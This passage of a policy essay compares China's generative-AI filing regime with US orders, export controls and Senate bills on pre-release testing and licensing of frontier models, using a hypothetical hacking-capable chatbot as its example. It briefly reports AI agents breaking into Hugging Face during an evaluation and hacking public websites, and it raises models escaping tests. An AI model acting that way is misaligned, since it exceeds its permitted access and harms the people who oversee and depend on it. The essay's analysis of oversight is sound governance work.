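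In China, both the company and officials test the model, mainly for the content of its output. Under the 2023 US order, companies reported the results of their own tests, which covered dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under the 2026 order, government testers assess models, but only for cyber abilities. This testing covers a risk largely absent from China's filing process and leaves out nearly everything Chinese officials look for.

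The CAC can keep a service off the market by withholding its filing number. Neither US order gives officials comparable power, but the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls. In both countries, officials have been stricter in practice than the text of the main rules suggests. Affected companies have few procedural protections in either country. The US export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

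After release, a Chinese provider must correct illegal output, report it and answer inspectors' questions. The 2026 order imposes no equivalent duties, but Anthropic accepted some in its private agreement with the Commerce Department, and the state laws require large developers to report serious incidents.

### The example model in the United States

The company's chatbot took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, half the threshold in the 2023 order, so the company would not have had to report it. Yet the order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, but the company's cluster is too small. Training for 100 days requires an average of about 5.8 × 10^18 operations per second. Even if the chips ran at only 40% of their maximum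 speed, the cluster's capacity would be about a seventh of the threshold.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would miss the model for the same reason. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would catch it.

The model's size doesn't determine whether the 2026 order covers it. Without safeguards, the model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks, and the company asks the government whether that makes it a covered frontier model. Outsiders can't predict the answer because the threshold is classified. If the answer is yes and the company plans to give the model to its first partners on 31 March, officials can have access from 1 March. In April, a few banks and electricity companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, before a public launch planned for May. The company doesn't have to change the chatbot's frank political answers, because the benchmark doesn't cover them.

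If officials want stronger safeguards and ask for another month, the company can lawfully refuse and launch in May. But the Commerce Department could then bar foreign nationals from using the model, and a company that can't check its users' nationality would have to shut the service down for everyone. The company would probably agree to wait to avoid that risk.

The later release of the weights may not be reviewed at all. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three unnamed people, the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. The order contains no such exemption, since it defines covered models by their cyber abilities, not by how companies distribute them. If the report is right, the exemption comes from the unpublished framework.

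Open models still trailed the best American ones when Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote, which makes the exemption easier to defend. But the gap was already closing, and the CNBC report in ChinaTechNews said in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

Under the exemption, officials could spend a month examining the example company's chatbot as an online service and then not review the downloadable version, whose safeguards are much easier to remove. The company might even avoid the review entirely by publishing the weights first. Export controls would offer little protection, because US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download freely.

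## Whether China's filing system is a model for licensing frontier AI

Western proposals to license frontier models date from the same summer as the Interim Measures. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and monitor it afterwards.

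### What the proposals would require

US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further that September with a framework for licensing AI companies. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. It could audit applicants, and licensed companies would have to test their models before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

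In September 2025 the two senators introduced a different kind of bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that didn't comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day it was in violation.

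The bill requires a company to take the tests but not to pass them. Officials would report the risks they found, but no clause lets them block a release over bad results. However, the bill doesn't define "participate" or give officials a deadline to finish testing, so the energy secretary could delay a release by treating a company's participation as incomplete, much as Chinese officials withhold a filing number. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing.

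The compute threshold would exclude the example company's chatbot. Going by what Kaplan wrote about Anthropic's training runs, it would also exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote after AI agents hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

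A separate Senate draft comes closer to licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

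### The case for learning from China

Supporters of licensing want officials to see a model before the public does and to be able to hold it back. Bit Wise and Pi and colleagues both found that China already has these powers in practice, which shows that a government can build such a system out of a filing procedure.

The officials also got better at their work. When they began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022, they understood the technology only crudely, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). They then spent years designing tests and going through the results with companies. Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

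China also built its system in stages. Officials first extended the register from recommendation algorithms to generative AI, then in 2025 added rules on labelling AI-generated content to the same procedure. Pi and colleagues call this "regulatory scaffolding". A government could likewise start with a simple register of frontier models and add tests as its staff learned how to run them.

Another advantage of China's system is that companies can read most of the rules. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, points out that Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Measures took effect, and argues that published requirements help companies that prepare for them. American developers, by contrast, face a secret benchmark and an unpublished framework. China's advantage is only partial, though, because the officials' own test questions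 are also secret.

Carvao's Forbes article *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) attributes testing in both China and the US to the same concern, that enforcement after release may come too late. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Working with Anthropic and OpenAI, it found weaknesses that the companies later fixed.

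CAISI gained its experience through voluntary agreements, which complicates the argument from China. Regulators seem to learn through repeated contact with companies, which doesn't require the power to refuse a release. Sheehan himself says Washington "shouldn't just imitate Beijing's approach" and recommends expanding CAISI's kind of direct work with developers. The weakness of voluntary testing is that a company can stop cooperating. In deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert comments, deBlanc-Knowles finds it easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for officials.

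### The case against

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an official who can keep a product off the market can ask for almost anything in return for approval. A government might at first require safeguards against helping users build cyberweapons. A later administration could tell a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". The company would probably give in, because it would lose revenue every week it argued.

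Loesel cites China as a warning, and its history supports part of the argument. Officials turned a register that companies could join after launch into an approval system, without any new law requiring approval. But Sheehan says the main goal of the 2023 rules was to stop models from producing banned content, so the system didn't begin as a safety check that officials later used for censorship. China is therefore better evidence that a filing duty can easily become a licence than that a licence for dangerous capabilities would become a licence for speech.

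In a May 2026 article, Loesel prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, with companies sharing models a few weeks before release. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI delayed a launch at the administration's request. Officials could extract concessions without a licensing law, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't by itself remove the danger Loesel describes. A law could even reduce that danger by limiting what officials may ask for.

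Carvao wants Congress to limit reviews to a narrow class of models and specified risks, set a deadline for finishing them, and require rights of appeal and some public reporting. China's filing system is not a model for these protections, because it applies to nearly every public chatbot and gives companies no clear right to a timely decision or an appeal.

### What filing has cost Chinese companies

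Filing slowed the industry at first. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for a decision, while others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI into industrial applications. Bit Wise suggested that more firms might turn to business customers, or launch overseas while they waited for approval at home.

The CAC then sped up approvals, accepting 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones. Sheehan argues that China largely caught up while it had the most burdensome AI rules in the world, in response to the common objection that licensing would let China win the AI race.

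The catch-up by Chinese companies is good evidence that strict rules don't make progress impossible. It doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because we don't know how the companies would have done without them. Sheehan attributes the catch-up mainly to researchers, engineering and the resources of large technology companies, and says that regulation didn't cause it. These strengths could have outweighed substantial harm from the rules. A comparison of the best models also leaves out the companies that gave up on generative AI, which may account for a large part of that harm.

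The Measures also do not apply to research. A laboratory could keep training better models while officials reviewed its chatbot, so the quality of China's best models is a poor measure of the harm from delayed launches. Pi and colleagues note that DeepSeek was listed in the older algorithm register by June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

China also caught up under rules that were burdensome but getting lighter. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders gave up some control between late 2022 and early 2025 to help companies catch up, because they were worried about the economy and surprised by ChatGPT. They suggest that officials may also have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

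The rules may even have helped the AI industry by reassuring investors. Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that investors, officials and judges find signs of what the leadership wants in Chinese laws, as well as formal requirements. Between 2020 and 2022, a government crackdown cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and investors feared that AI would be next. The final Measures were much softer than the draft, and ministries responsible for economic growth signed them alongside the CAC. Zhang reads this as a sign to investors that supporters of AI development had won the argument, and to regulators and courts that they should treat the industry leniently.

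Local governments also subsidize filing. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, so some companies receive money as well as permission to launch. If another country copied the procedure without the subsidy or the political reassurance, its companies might find it much more burdensome.

China's leniency may give companies a short-term advantage, but it also risks letting regulation lag behind the technology until there is an accident, so Zhang doesn't conclude that China has found the right balance.

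China has accepted more than a thousand filings, many from small companies, whereas a frontier licence might cover a handful of developers that can easily afford lawyers and testers. Their main burden would be delay. Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". By that standard, the months that some Chinese companies waited would be hard to defend unless officials had found a serious danger.

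### Replacing the political test

Hogue-Spears thinks China could extend its filing system to dangerous capabilities without a new legal theory. Officials would write standards for which models need extra review and what evidence their developers must submit. They could keep the rest of the procedure, in which they get test access before release, request changes, and then issue a filing number.

Much of that procedure can be separated from politics. A frontier regulator could use China's practice of asking for one test account with moderation filters and one without, since it too would want to know what a model does when its outer safeguards fail. The tests themselves are harder to borrow, because in a Chinese content test the examiner only has to ask a question, read the answer and decide whether it is acceptable.

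To test a model's hacking ability, examiners have to give it software tools, realistic targets and enough time, and they have to be skilled at getting good work out of it. If the model fails, it may be incapable, or the examiners may have set it up badly. Biological tests are harder still, because no one can safely let a model help make a real pathogen. Examiners use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, or trials that compare novices with and without the model's help.

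A pass mark based on averages also makes little sense for such abilities. A Chinese service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. If the same 90% mark applied to the example chatbot, it could break into four of the 40 practice networks and be approved. One successful attack on a hospital or power grid can harm thousands of people, whereas a forbidden political answer reaches one person. Officials need to know the worst hacking the model can do and how hard it would be for a user to get it to do that.

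The skill Chinese regulators have gained may not transfer easily to licensing frontier AI. The CAC grew out of an office in the Communist Party's propaganda department, as Zhang notes, and its experience is in controlling information. It could hire specialists or use outside laboratories, but the work would still be new to the agency. Pi and colleagues already doubt whether officials can verify all the technical material companies send them.

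Chinese leaders take catastrophic risk more seriously than they did in 2023. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi Jinping warned a Politburo study session of unprecedented risks from AI. Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those foreign developers had signed in Seoul. A few weeks later, the China AI Safety and Development Association began work as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to Hogue-Spears, Xi called in July 2026 for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control".

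These concerns have not yet led to a required test, and the current filing standard doesn't include tests of hacking or biological ability. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, has a broader scope. Hogue-Spears says that it grades systems by intelligence and scale of use, names loss of human control as a risk, and calls for emergency stops under human authority. But the framework is non-binding, so it doesn't require capability tests before filing. ifeng reported that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It is not yet clear whether those standards will include tests for dangerous capabilities.

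### What a check at release misses

Checking a model just before public release makes sense for political content, because a chatbot that no one outside the company can reach will not spread banned opinions. But a model that is very good at hacking can cause harm before release, if employees misuse it, thieves copy its weights or it escapes from a test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a licence for public release would not by itself have covered that evaluation.

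The Chinese rules also exclude services offered only to people abroad, so a Chinese developer can sell overseas access to a model it has never filed at home. This exclusion fits the purpose of the Measures, because foreign users' political conversations are not the CAC's main concern. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to cover these services too, since an attacker can strike from anywhere.

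The Chinese government has begun to address foreign access by means other than its filing system. Hogue-Spears reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A month earlier, the US government had also used trade powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. Neither government could have relied on an ordinary release check to decide which foreigners may use a model.

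The 2025 Senate bill covers more of the period before release. Its definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run, and officials could ask for the weights of an unreleased model. But its ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company that cooperated with the tests could keep using a model in-house even if they showed it was dangerous.

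Moving the licence to the start of training would close part of this gap, but officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They could examine the company's security, testing plans and rules for internal use. They would still need to examine the model later, perhaps more than once, since its abilities can change with further training or better tools.

Suppose the example company uses its chatbot internally for six months before launching it. Engineers let it search widely used software for flaws, and it finds hundreds. The Chinese filing duty hasn't begun, and the Senate bill doesn't apply because the model is below 10^26 operations. If an employee sells the list of flaws, or someone steals the weights, the damage will happen before the company applies for permission to release anything.
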